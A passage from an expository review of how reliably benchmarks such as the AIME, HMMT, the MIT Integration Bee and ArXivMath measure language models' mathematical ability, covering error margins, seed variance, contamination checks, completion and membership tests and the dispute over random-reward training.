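Var(p)/(nK) + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK).

This margin is too wide for performance on this paper, because the first term should not be there, and too narrow for performance on another paper, because the first term should be divided by n alone. Miller had warned against this kind of pooling, which treats four answers to one question as if they were answers to four different questions.

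If a model's chance p of solving a question is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the paper, MathArena's margin for a score of 50% is 8.9 points. The margin should be 7.3 points for this paper and 12.7 for another like it.

To check their practice of averaging over four runs, Balunovic and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each HMMT problem with each of four models, and split them into 25 sets of four. The 25 scores for each model were close together, which they take as support for the practice. This is good evidence that four runs are enough to measure performance on those problems. But all 25 scores come from the same problems, so the check could not show how much a score depends on which problems were selected.

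They also use a permutation test to calculate a range for each model's rank. To compare two models, the test pairs their answers to each problem and randomly decides whether to swap each pair, repeating this many times. If the real difference in scores is larger than nearly all the differences after swapping, the higher-scoring model counts as significantly better. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it.

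This test has the same weakness if, as the paper describes, it swaps individual answers. Suppose one model always solves two problems that another never solves, and they do equally well on the rest. With four attempts at each problem, eight pairs of answers favour the first model, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. But only two problems separate the models, and swapping all four answers to a problem together would give 0.5. The smaller value is right for the questions on this exam, but the larger one is a better guide to how the models would compare on the next exam.

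The AIME leaves much of the ranking uncertain, even with margins of error that may be too narrow. GPT-5 had the highest score, but its rank could be anywhere from 1 to 9, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's anywhere from 8 to 25. Ranges like these are more informative than error bars on separate scores, as *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues at length. On the 20 Project Euler problems, the margin is as large as 10.9 points, so either GPT-5 (55.0%) or o4-mini (43.8%) could rank higher, but both are clearly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (12.5%).

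Some newer benchmarks report variation between tasks separately from variation between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests programming agents on 100 tasks with five runs each, bases its main error bars on the variation between tasks and uses paired tests to compare models. It gives the variation between runs as a separate figure that applies only to a fixed set of tasks.

### Gains on the AIME that disappeared

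After DeepSeek released its R1 models in January 2025, many research groups trained small models further and reported higher AIME scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested how much such scores depend on choices unrelated to mathematical ability.

They gave nine models the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts off a program's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds on their small benchmarks. The 15-point figure is probably a range between runs, because random variation in answers to 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. The largest standard deviation for the AIME in their own table is 8.9. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is large when a paper reports a 5-point gain from one run.

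Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which limits how many unlikely words the model may choose from, moved them by up to 8. Models did worse if the prompt left out the formatting they were trained on, or if a limit on output length cut off their reasoning.

The same model run on five computer clusters got AIME scores up to 8 points apart, even with each score averaged over several seeds. Some of that gap is probably luck, because with ten seeds per cluster, the best and worst of five identical clusters would typically differ by four or five points. Two evaluation programs gave one model 22.2% and 17.7%, but with only three seeds each, chance could easily explain that difference.

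Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions, using ten random seeds for each AIME paper. The table shows the average scores and the standard deviations across seeds for DeepSeek's smallest R1 model and five models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
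| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, including the AIME. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models, these gains disappeared. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. FastCuRL did better on the 2024 AIME but showed no significant gain on the 2025 exam.

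They also list STILL-3 among the models with no significant improvement, which is true only for one of the two questions. Its lead of 6 points on the 2024 paper is about 2.6 times the standard error that ten seeds leave, so it probably was better at those 30 problems. On the 2025 paper the lead shrank to 1.7 points. LIMR, trained from a different model, is a clearer case. It scored 10 points above its starting model on the 2024 paper and about 1 point below it on the 2025 one. More seeds would not have revealed this, because only different problems could. (Training may also have favoured the older problems, as it would if copies of them were in the training data.)

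Larger gains held up. OpenThinker-7B, trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, scored 30.5% and 26.0% on the two papers, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks as small as the AIME. Following that advice would have shown that the Open-RS gains were unreliable, and testing on a second exam paper would have shown the same for LIMR's.

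### Large differences and pooled papers

Balunovic and colleagues accept that their contests are small, but reply that people have long used small contests to judge students, and that MathArena can distinguish most models. The comparison with students is only partly convincing, because a contest needs a cutoff and the MIT qualifier rewards performance on the day. Its organisers do not have to show that someone with 14 right answers is really better than someone with 13.

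Thirty questions are enough to rank two models when their scores are far apart. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-4o scored 11.7% and GPT-5 scored 95.0%, a gap of 25 problems out of 30, which any reasonable statistical test would find significant.

Smaller differences can also be detectable if the evaluator pairs the questions and averages over many attempts. In a paired comparison, the variance formula applies to the difference between two models' chances on each question. If the same questions are hard for both models, that difference varies little between questions, and more attempts can remove most of the remaining random variation. Wang measured this for many pairs of models and found that random variation in their answers was usually larger than the variation due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single attempts can detect a gap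 of 11 points or more between two typical models scoring near 50%. Pairing and averaging together reduce this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. If the AIME behaved the same way, the same method could detect differences of roughly 5 to 9 points on its 30 problems.

Wang also considers whether sample size matters when the problems are very hard. Once models solve some of a benchmark's problems and miss others, a small set of hard problems needs the same statistics as a small set of easy ones. Nobody would object to a sample of one, though, if a model solved a famous open problem.

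The most direct remedy is to pool contests. MathArena's average over the AIME, HMMT and two other university contests covers 130 problems, with margins of 2.4 to 3.5 points for the leading models. GPT-5's possible ranks narrow from 1–9 to 1–4, although fewer models took all four contests. Pooling also strengthens part of the evidence from Gregg's experiment with 300 old qualifier questions. GPT-4o's gain of at least 14 points from the calculus textbook is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin for a difference between two such scores is about 8 points, even without pairing.

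Pooled questions add less information if they resemble each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems made by changing the names and numbers in fixed templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The usual intervals around these scores stayed about as wide, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time instead of 99%. Similarly, a hundred versions of question 17 from the 2026 qualifier would give little more information than one version.

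A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions from each source and ρ measures how alike a model's results are within a source. ρ was about 0.74 for the GSM-Symbolic templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. If questions from the same year's qualifier were as loosely related as those programming tasks, the interval for 15 pooled papers of 20 questions would be about 30% wider than the usual formula gives.

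The correction needs results from several years, because one paper can't show how much papers differ. Qiu found that resampling whole sources failed completely when all the tasks came from one project. For the same reason, the intervals for LADDER apply to another 20 questions of the same kind and difficulty, but the next qualifier might be harder. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 model averaged 52.3% on the 2024 AIME and 39.0% on the 2025 one, over ten seeds each. An interval calculated from the 2024 runs alone would not have indicated that drop.

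Small contests are least useful for comparing the best models. A model that answers all 30 questions correctly could still have a true success rate of 88%. With one attempt per question, a second model would have to miss at least six before the results could distinguish the two. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that MathArena has retired its contest benchmarks because models had become too good for them. MathArena's three active sets contain 157, 163 and 53 questions from recent research papers. A model that scored 80% on the smallest set, with one attempt per question, would still have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

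## Comparing scores on old and new papers

Researchers can look for leaked problems by testing a model on exam papers from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the older papers, and the newer ones are no harder, leakage is a likely cause.

The size of the gap depends on how good the model already is. Suppose that it would solve a share s of a paper unaided, and that it has memorised the answers to a share f of the problems, easy and hard alike. It then scores

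s + f(1 − s),

because a memorised answer helps only on a problem that the model would otherwise have missed. A model that would solve 40% unaided and has memorised a quarter of the answers scores 55%.

The weak point of this comparison is its assumption that the newer papers are no harder. A 15-point gap could also mean that the older paper was easier, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

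For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI paid people to write more than a thousand new word problems resembling those in GSM8K, with similar numbers of steps and similar success rates among human solvers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, GSM1k, than on GSM8K, while the strongest models lost little. Matching the two sets makes for a clean comparison, but AIME-level problems are much harder to write and match.

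### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

Contest organisers already write new problems every year, and the scores of thousands of students show how hard those problems are. Balunovic and colleagues built MathArena to test models on these problems. They ran models on each contest between a few hours and a few days after it ended, which left developers too little time to train on the problems. MathArena's leaderboard flags any model that came out after the contest. A program marked the short answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked them again, and the researchers checked every answer on which the two results differed. By the time of the 2025 paper, they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, for about $2,000.

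One check for leakage compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using students' results to allow for differences in difficulty. Suppose a student at the 90th percentile scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that scored 50% on the 2025 paper would then be expected to score about 60% on the 2024 paper, and only the part of its 2024 score above 60% would count as excess. This assumes that the entrants were about equally strong in both years.

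Many models exceeded the human line, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, exceeded it by about 40%. The gap was much smaller on HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues suggest this is because the contest is less prominent, so its problems are less likely to be in training data.

The 40% figure for QwQ may be a relative excess rather than a difference in percentage points. The model scored 33.3% on the 2025 AIME. If students found the two papers equally hard, an excess of 40 percentage points would put its 2024 score at about 73%, while a relative excess of 40% would put it at about 47%. Alibaba reported 50% when it announced the model, which fits a relative excess better.

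The number of models above the line is also weaker evidence of a leak than it looks, because they all answered the same 60 problems. If the 2024 paper suited language models better than it suited students, every model would be above the line without any leak. With four attempts per problem and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the difference between scores on two 30-problem papers has a margin of error of about 18 points, due to the choice of problems and the randomness in the answers. The mix of subjects could contribute to such a difference. MathArena's models averaged 69% in number theory and 49% in combinatorics, but replacing four combinatorics problems with four in number theory would raise a typical score by less than 3 points.

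The HMMT result makes leakage more believable. Models usually score lower on HMMT than on the AIME, so memorising answers can raise their HMMT scores more. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0% on the 2025 AIME and 41.7% on HMMT. By the formula above, memorising a fifth of an equally hard older paper would add 6 points on the AIME and nearly 12 on HMMT. The smaller gap on HMMT therefore suggests a cause specific to the 2024 AIME.

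Choosing between versions of a model, as well as memorised answers, could have inflated scores on AIME 2024. The exam was among the most widely used mathematics benchmarks, and a developer who keeps whichever version scores best on it will raise the score without training the model on any of its problems. Balunovic and colleagues count this as contamination too. A model may still be good at mathematics even if test problems leaked, as o3-mini's strong result on the 2025 AIME showed when that exam was new.

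### New papers with old problems

A new exam paper can contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, OpenAI's web-searching agent, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They list eight AIME problems and one HMMT problem with similar versions online, mostly on question-and-answer sites.

The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

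9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 must divide 56. It is also greater than 16, so it is 28 or 56, which makes b either 21 or 49 and the answer 70. Someone had already asked on Quora in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. A model that had learned that page would have only the addition left to do.

Problem 17 is a looser match. It asks which positive whole numbers n make 3(n + 3)(n² + 9) divisible by n + 2. Dividing by n + 2 leaves a remainder of 39, so n + 2 must be 3, 13 or 39. The earlier version, on Mathematics Stack Exchange, involves different expressions in n, so only its method is useful here.

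The eight problems make up more than a quarter of the AIME set. Balunovic and colleagues say that they are mostly easier problems and don't affect the overall results. That is reasonable for strong models, since a model that would solve 90% of them anyway can gain at most 0.8 of a problem, or less than 3 percentage points. It is less safe for weak models such as GPT-4o, whose score of 11.7% amounts to three and a half problems, all of which could have come from these eight. Near-duplicates also raise scores on a new paper, which hides part of any gap between its scores and those on a leaked old one.

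### Thousands of dated forum problems

With only thirty problems a year, scores depend a lot on chance. Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) used a larger set in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*. Their benchmark, LiveAoPSBench, consists of problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum, where students discuss contest mathematics, along with the date each problem was posted. Language models picked out the questions and extracted answers from the discussion. Two models then rewrote each solution independently, and the researchers dropped questions where the two final answers differed. This left 5,216 questions from 2023 and 3,863 from January to August 2024. Ten graduate students checked a tenth of the 2024 set and judged 92% of those answers correct.

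All 18 models in the month-by-month results did worse on the 2024 questions. The table shows four of them, with accuracy in percent.

| Model | 2023 | 2024 | Lowest month | Highest month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 42.0 | 40.6 | 33.2 (August 2024) | 46.2 (October 2023) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9 | 34.0 | 28.4 (August 2024) | 41.4 (March 2024) |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 33.1 | 30.1 | 24.2 (August 2024) | 36.9 (May 2023) |
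| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.8 | 11.8 | 8.7 (January 2024) | 16.9 (July 2023) |

Mahdavi and colleagues report declines of between 2.4% and 23.6%. These seem to be relative figures, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fall from 34.9 to 34.0 is 2.4% of its score. In percentage points, the yearly declines range from 0.8 to 3.0. In their abstract, they suggest that success on older problems may come from exposure in training "rather than true reasoning ability". The declines are far too small to support that claim.

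Harder questions, rather than exposure, could explain the whole decline, because LiveAoPSBench has no human results to correct for difficulty. Difficulty clearly varies. Qwen2.5-Math-72B's score rose by almost 11 points between September and October 2023, while the margin of error for a difference between two such months is about 7. Slightly harder questions in 2024 than in 2023 would have lowered the scores of all 18 models. The Qwen2.5-Math models also came out in September 2024, after the last question in the set, so even the 2024 questions may not have been new to them.

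Searching training data for the questions gives better evidence that older ones are more exposed. Mahdavi and colleagues looked for runs of ten words that their questions shared with Numina, a large set of training problems released in July 2024. The share of questions with such a match fell from 13.2% for early 2023 to 6.9% for May to August 2024. Some matches may be stock phrases, but a question from a recent forum post can also match because people often post old problems. The researchers removed questions with wording from several common training sets but acknowledge that rephrased old problems may remain.

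### Old and new Integration Bee papers

*LADDER* reports scores on the January 2025 Integration Bee qualifier, but not on older qualifiers under the same conditions. The 2025 qualifier was almost certainly new to DeepSeek's version of Qwen, and the other models in the paper were released before 2025.

Gregg's experiment provides scores on older papers for two of the models. GPT-4o scored 39% on the 2010 to 2024 papers, and *LADDER* reports a score of 42% on the 2025 paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on the old papers, and the model that *LADDER* calls Claude 3.5 scored 32% on the new one. Neither pair shows the drop that leaked answers would cause. But Gregg told the models to give only the solution, which probably lowered their scores on the old papers and could have cancelled out a benefit from leaks. The larger difference, 3 points, is also less than one question on the 2025 paper.

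A proper test would run one model on all the papers in the same way. For GPT-4o, the 2024, 2025 and 2026 papers provide 60 new questions to compare with about 280 old ones. Even with very many attempts at each question, the margin of error on the difference in scores would be around 8 percentage points if success rates are again spread evenly. Most years would also have no human results to compare with.

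Recurring question types complicate the idea of a new paper here as well. Question 12 on the 2025 qualifier was an endless nest of roots, and so is question 12 on the paper that MIT set in 2026. It asks for the integral from 0 to 1 of

y = √(x² + x + √(x² + x + …)).

Squaring gives y² = x² + x + y, which rearranges to (y + x)(y − x − 1) = 0. Since y is positive, y = x + 1, and the integral is 3/2. The 2025 question needed a series for e. The two questions are not near-duplicates, because a student who had practised on the 2025 question would recognise the look of the 2026 one but would still have to find a different method.

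Question 4 on the 2026 paper is more exposed. It asks for the integral from −1 to 1 of

|x + |x + … + |x + |x||…||,

with 2026 copies of x. For positive x the expression is 2026x, which contributes 1013. For negative x, each added copy switches the value between −x and 0, and an even number of copies leaves it at 0. The answer is 1013. With 2025 copies, the positive half contributes 1012.5 and the negative half 0.5, so the answer is 1013 again. A model that had memorised a version written for the previous year would get this one right without changing anything. The first four questions on the paper all contain the number 2026, which makes their wording new but not their mathematics.

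### Which exams researchers used in 2026

Researchers still often test on older AIME papers. In *SOD*, a May 2026 paper on training small models to use tools, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They write that recent problems reduce the risk of contamination because they are "unlikely to appear in pre-training corpora of models with earlier knowledge cutoffs". This is true of such models, but Alibaba released Qwen3 in late April 2025, more than a year after the 2024 AIME and over two months after the 2025 one. The 2024 problems had been online long enough to be in its training data, and the 2025 problems could have been added late in training, though the dates don't show that they were.

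A leak would matter less to the main comparison in *SOD*, which tests several training methods on the same starting models, so any problems that Qwen3 had seen would have been available to every method. A leak would matter more to the claim that a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 26.13% on the 2025 AIME, which Zhong and colleagues believe is a first for a model under a billion parameters.

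*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), also from May, added the 2026 AIME and HMMT. Its method trains a model to solve problems despite misleading hints that the model writes for itself. The researchers state that the 2026 contests came after their starting models' training cutoffs, and the models' release dates confirm this. The table shows the starting models' scores in percent, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

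| Starting model | Released | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Summer 2025 | 61.5 | 48.8 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | Summer 2025 | 75.0 | 60.6 | 75.1 |

The largest model scored 14 points higher on the 2024 AIME than on the 2025 one, most likely because the 2025 paper was harder for it. The model did as well on the 2026 paper as on the 2024 one, though the 2026 problems can't have been in its training data. The 2025 paper, on which it scored lower, was already public when the model came out. Comparing only the 2024 and 2025 papers would have been misleading, because the gap might have suggested a serious leak of the 2024 paper.

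Qwen2.5-7B fits the leakage pattern better. Only the 2024 paper existed when the model was released, and the model scored about twice as high on that paper as on either later one. But the difference is about one and a half problems out of 30.

The new contests are most useful for checking whether gains from training carry over to new problems. Zhang and colleagues' *Seirênes* training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 12.8 points on the 2024 AIME and 14.0 on the 2026 AIME. The 2026 gain should have been much smaller if the training had mainly helped the model recall old answers. This is good evidence that the improvement applies to new problems, whatever the starting model had memorised.

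By September, several of the *SOD* researchers were using a newer contest. *USA* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on merging separately trained models, again tests Qwen3 models, this time on the 2025 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT. The models can't have seen the HMMT problems, which are newer than they are, but may have seen the AIME problems. The main table averages the two scores, so readers have to check the appendix to see whether a gain holds on HMMT.

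### When models score too high for the comparison

In the formula at the start, leaked answers add f(1 − s), so their effect shrinks as a model improves. A model that would solve 95% of a paper unaided can gain at most 5 percentage points from memorising the answers, or one and a half questions out of 30. GPT-5 was at that level on the 2025 AIME, so a comparison with the 2024 paper could show almost nothing about what it had memorised. A small gap for a leading model is therefore not evidence that its training data was free of leaked problems.

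Balunovic and colleagues correctly predicted in 2025 that short-answer contests might be saturated as early as 2026. Even the 30-billion-parameter model from *Seirênes*, which is small by current standards, scored 79.7% on the 2026 AIME after training, though only 49.0% on HMMT. The leading systems got perfect scores on the 2026 IMO, a much harder exam. Dekoninck and colleagues cite both contamination and saturation as reasons for retiring MathArena's contests, including the 2026 AIME, HMMT and USAMO.

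They had first tried to keep contests useful by choosing harder problems. In August 2025 they collected 12 problems from that year's competitions that GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 had all failed in four attempts each. They called this set Apex and made a companion set of 48 problems that the models had solved in some attempts but not all. Selecting problems this way puts the four models at a disadvantage, since some of their failures would have been bad luck. Like the AIME, both sets have since stopped being useful tests.

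### Questions from new research papers

MathArena's short-answer benchmark is now ArXivMath, which has a new edition nearly every month, based on recently posted papers. MathArena retires each edition after three months. Since August 2026, a language model has searched new papers for suitable results, turned each into a question with a single answer, and checked that the question doesn't depend on the paper or give the answer away. A person then reviews the question. One edition costs about $100 in model fees and takes a day of human work. In August, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem. Near-duplicates of those questions should be rare, because nobody had published the answers before.

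Models may run code but have no internet access, since a search could turn up the source paper. The table shows the percentage scores for the three latest editions.

| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

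Scores on old and new editions of ArXivMath can also be compared, because a model's release date falls between editions. Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, and take this as a sign that contamination is limited. But editions can differ in difficulty, as AIME papers do. All five models did worse on the October edition than on September's, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, fell by more than 18 points. With about 50 questions in each edition, a fall of that size is near the limit of what chance could produce. ArXivMath has no human results, so student scores can't show which edition was harder, as they can for contests.

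Across 28 models, ArXivMath scores had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems come from human experts. This supports the way ArXivMath's questions are made, but it doesn't rule out saturation. GPT-6.1 Sol already answers more than 90% of them correctly, only months after Dekoninck and colleagues changed their method to make the questions harder.

The other two benchmarks leave models more room to improve. The task in BrokenArXiv is to try to prove a claim that a recent paper has refuted. A response gets no points for claiming a proof, two out of three for stating that it couldn't find one, and three for pointing out that the claim is false. A model that always reported failure would therefore score 66.7%, higher than any open model. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%, although they were only about 7 points apart on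 that month's ArXivMath.

ArXivLean requires proofs in Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 47.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 39.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 35.8%. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that this format could eventually use open problems, by giving a model both a statement and its negation and asking it to prove either one. Training data could not contain a published proof of an open problem, so comparing old and new papers would be unnecessary.

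## Probing for memorised problems and planting them

A gap between scores on old and new papers can come from a leak or from a difference in difficulty. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by testing a single model for signs that a particular problem was in its training data. A completion test checks whether the model can continue the problem's text word for word, and a membership test measures the probability the model assigns to that text. Other researchers plant test problems in a model's training data to measure how much a leak raises the score and whether completion and membership tests detect it.

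### How a problem can leak

If question 17 from the 2026 qualifier, whose answer is √π/2, enters a model's training data, the question text alone helps little, because the model still has to work out the answer. If the data also includes MIT's answer sheet, the model can learn the answer without learning how to find it. A worked solution or forum discussion also explains the reflection argument, which helps with near-duplicates of the question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, identify GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems next to their official solutions as a likely source of leaks for models trained on web text.

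Developers may also train on synthetic variants of exam questions, as Simonds and Yoshiyama openly did in LADDER with the old qualifiers. A search of the training data for the original wording would miss these variants. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), earlier studies found that fairly small amounts of reworded test material can raise scores, just as exact copies can.

Keeping the version of a model that scores best on an exam can also inflate the score. Suppose that ten equally good versions each sit the AIME once, and that their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the ten will then score nearly 8 points above its true level on average. Neither a completion test nor a membership test could detect this, because no version trained on the problems. Leaderboards give developers an incentive to optimise directly for benchmarks, as Wang, Li and colleagues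 (2025) argue in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*.

A model with web access can also look up the problem and its answer during the test. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) treats this as separate from the risk of contaminated training data. Evaluators can prevent it by cutting off internet access, as MathArena does for ArXivMath.

### Completion tests

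One problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Wu and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B only these words. The model completed the question exactly as in the original, with the condition that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, although nothing in the opening words hints at 2²⁴. It also gave the correct answer, 7 (n has to be a divisor of 24 other than 1, and there are seven of those). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, given the same opening, produced a different question.

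Wu and colleagues repeated this with whole benchmarks, cutting each problem off after 80%, 60% or 40% of its text. The table gives the percentage of problems whose missing part each model reproduced exactly.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
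| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out in September 2024, so it can't have seen the problems in the last two rows. Given 80% of the text, it still completed five of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, probably because AIME problems often end in stock phrases, such as an instruction to find m + n. Completions at 80% are therefore weak evidence of memorisation without new problems for comparison. At 60%, the model completed none of the 130 new problems but six of the 30 from the 2024 AIME. The small sample matters less here than it does for a score, because even one long verbatim continuation is unlikely to happen by chance.

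The model could also answer questions it had not fully read. On the 2024 AIME it gave four correct answers when it saw the whole problems, and four when it saw only the first 40% of each. If these were the same four problems, its entire score could have come from memory. On the 2025 AIME it gave five correct answers to the whole problems and none when it saw 60% or less. Comparing the two scores, four against five, would have shown no sign of a leak. (Over 16 attempts per problem, the gap between the two papers did appear, with averages of 18.3% and 6.9%.)

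A model can fail to reproduce a problem for reasons that have little to do with its training data. The results above came from prompts without the markers that normally frame a conversation. With those markers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered none of the 2024 AIME problems from 60% or 40% of the text. Later training can have a similar effect. Qwen3-14B-Base reproduced ten of the 30 AIME 2024 problems from 60% of the text, but Qwen3-14B, the version people normally use, reproduced none. The additional training probably changed how the model continues text, and it may still have memorised the solutions. So although a successful completion is strong evidence of a leak, a failed one is only weak evidence against it, especially if the developer has not released the base model.

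The 2025 AIME was already public when Qwen3 came out, but none of the three base models that Wu and colleagues tested could complete any of its problems from 60% of the text. This is mildly reassuring for later studies that used the 2025 AIME to test Qwen3 models, such as *SOD*.

Completion tests are poorly suited to the Integration Bee. Most of its questions are short formulas, and a model given the beginning of "x² sin(x)" can guess the rest without having been trained on MIT's exam paper. The tests also miss a model that has learned an answer from a reworded version of the problem.

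### Random rewards and the dispute over Qwen

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of reward errors. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the training must have drawn on something the model already had. Wu and colleagues suspected that it drew on memorised answers.

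They also found a more ordinary cause of the gain from random rewards. Before this training, the model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the conversation markers and 72.2% without them. That difference nearly equals the gain, so much of the training may simply have taught the model to handle the format.

To test for memorisation, the researchers generated arithmetic problems by computer, with five or ten steps each, and trained the model on 700 problems of each length. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but its progress was unstable and unreliable with random ones, and its performance collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination rather than mathematical strength. This conclusion is less secure than the completion results, because novelty is not the only difference between long decimal calculations and competition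 problems. The rewards also differed, since an answer close to the correct number earned partial credit.

*Mirage or Method?*, by a different group (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), soon reported gains from random rewards on problems that showed no sign of a leak. On one category of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 27.2% to 53.6% with random rewards and to 82.4% with correct ones. The model had completed none of these problems, even when given 80% of the text. Random rewards did not help on most tasks that the model was bad at. *Mirage or Method?* therefore attributes the gains to skills the model already has, whether or not it has seen the test.

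In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 with random rewards, before the training became unstable. The effect therefore isn't limited to Qwen, but this result is weak evidence against contamination, because they describe both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 as contaminated on MATH-500. Their result for the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more useful, because that model may also have seen the test but did not improve in the same way, so a leak alone isn't enough to produce the gains.

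Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, defended the contamination explanation with experiments on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They copied activity from the model trained on random or wrong rewards into the original model, one layer at a time, and concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of memorised answers. They could raise or lower performance on the contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which would also happen if the model had only learned to present its answer properly.

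The most recent experiments make it difficult to attribute every gain to leaked problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo 2, an open model, from different points in its training. Two of these versions were trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The test problems were new, though the later version had trained on more task-focused data, which could have included similar problems.

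In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random strings, which contain no problem that the model could remember. The best of 32 runs still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. Results varied widely between runs, so the best one overstates what the method usually achieves, but it shows that large gains are possible without leaked training questions.

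*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. The replies show that a gain from random rewards is not a reliable sign of a leak, but none of them undermines the finding that Qwen2.5 had memorised a large part of MATH-500 and some of the 2024 AIME.

### Membership tests

A membership test uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of a text, one after another. The simplest statistic is the average loss,

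loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where pᵢ is the probability of word i (strictly, token i) given the words before it. Suppose that a model gives five successive words the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The loss is 0.31. If the fourth word is a number such as 2²⁴, a model that had never seen the problem might give it a probability of only 0.01, and the loss would rise to 1.05.

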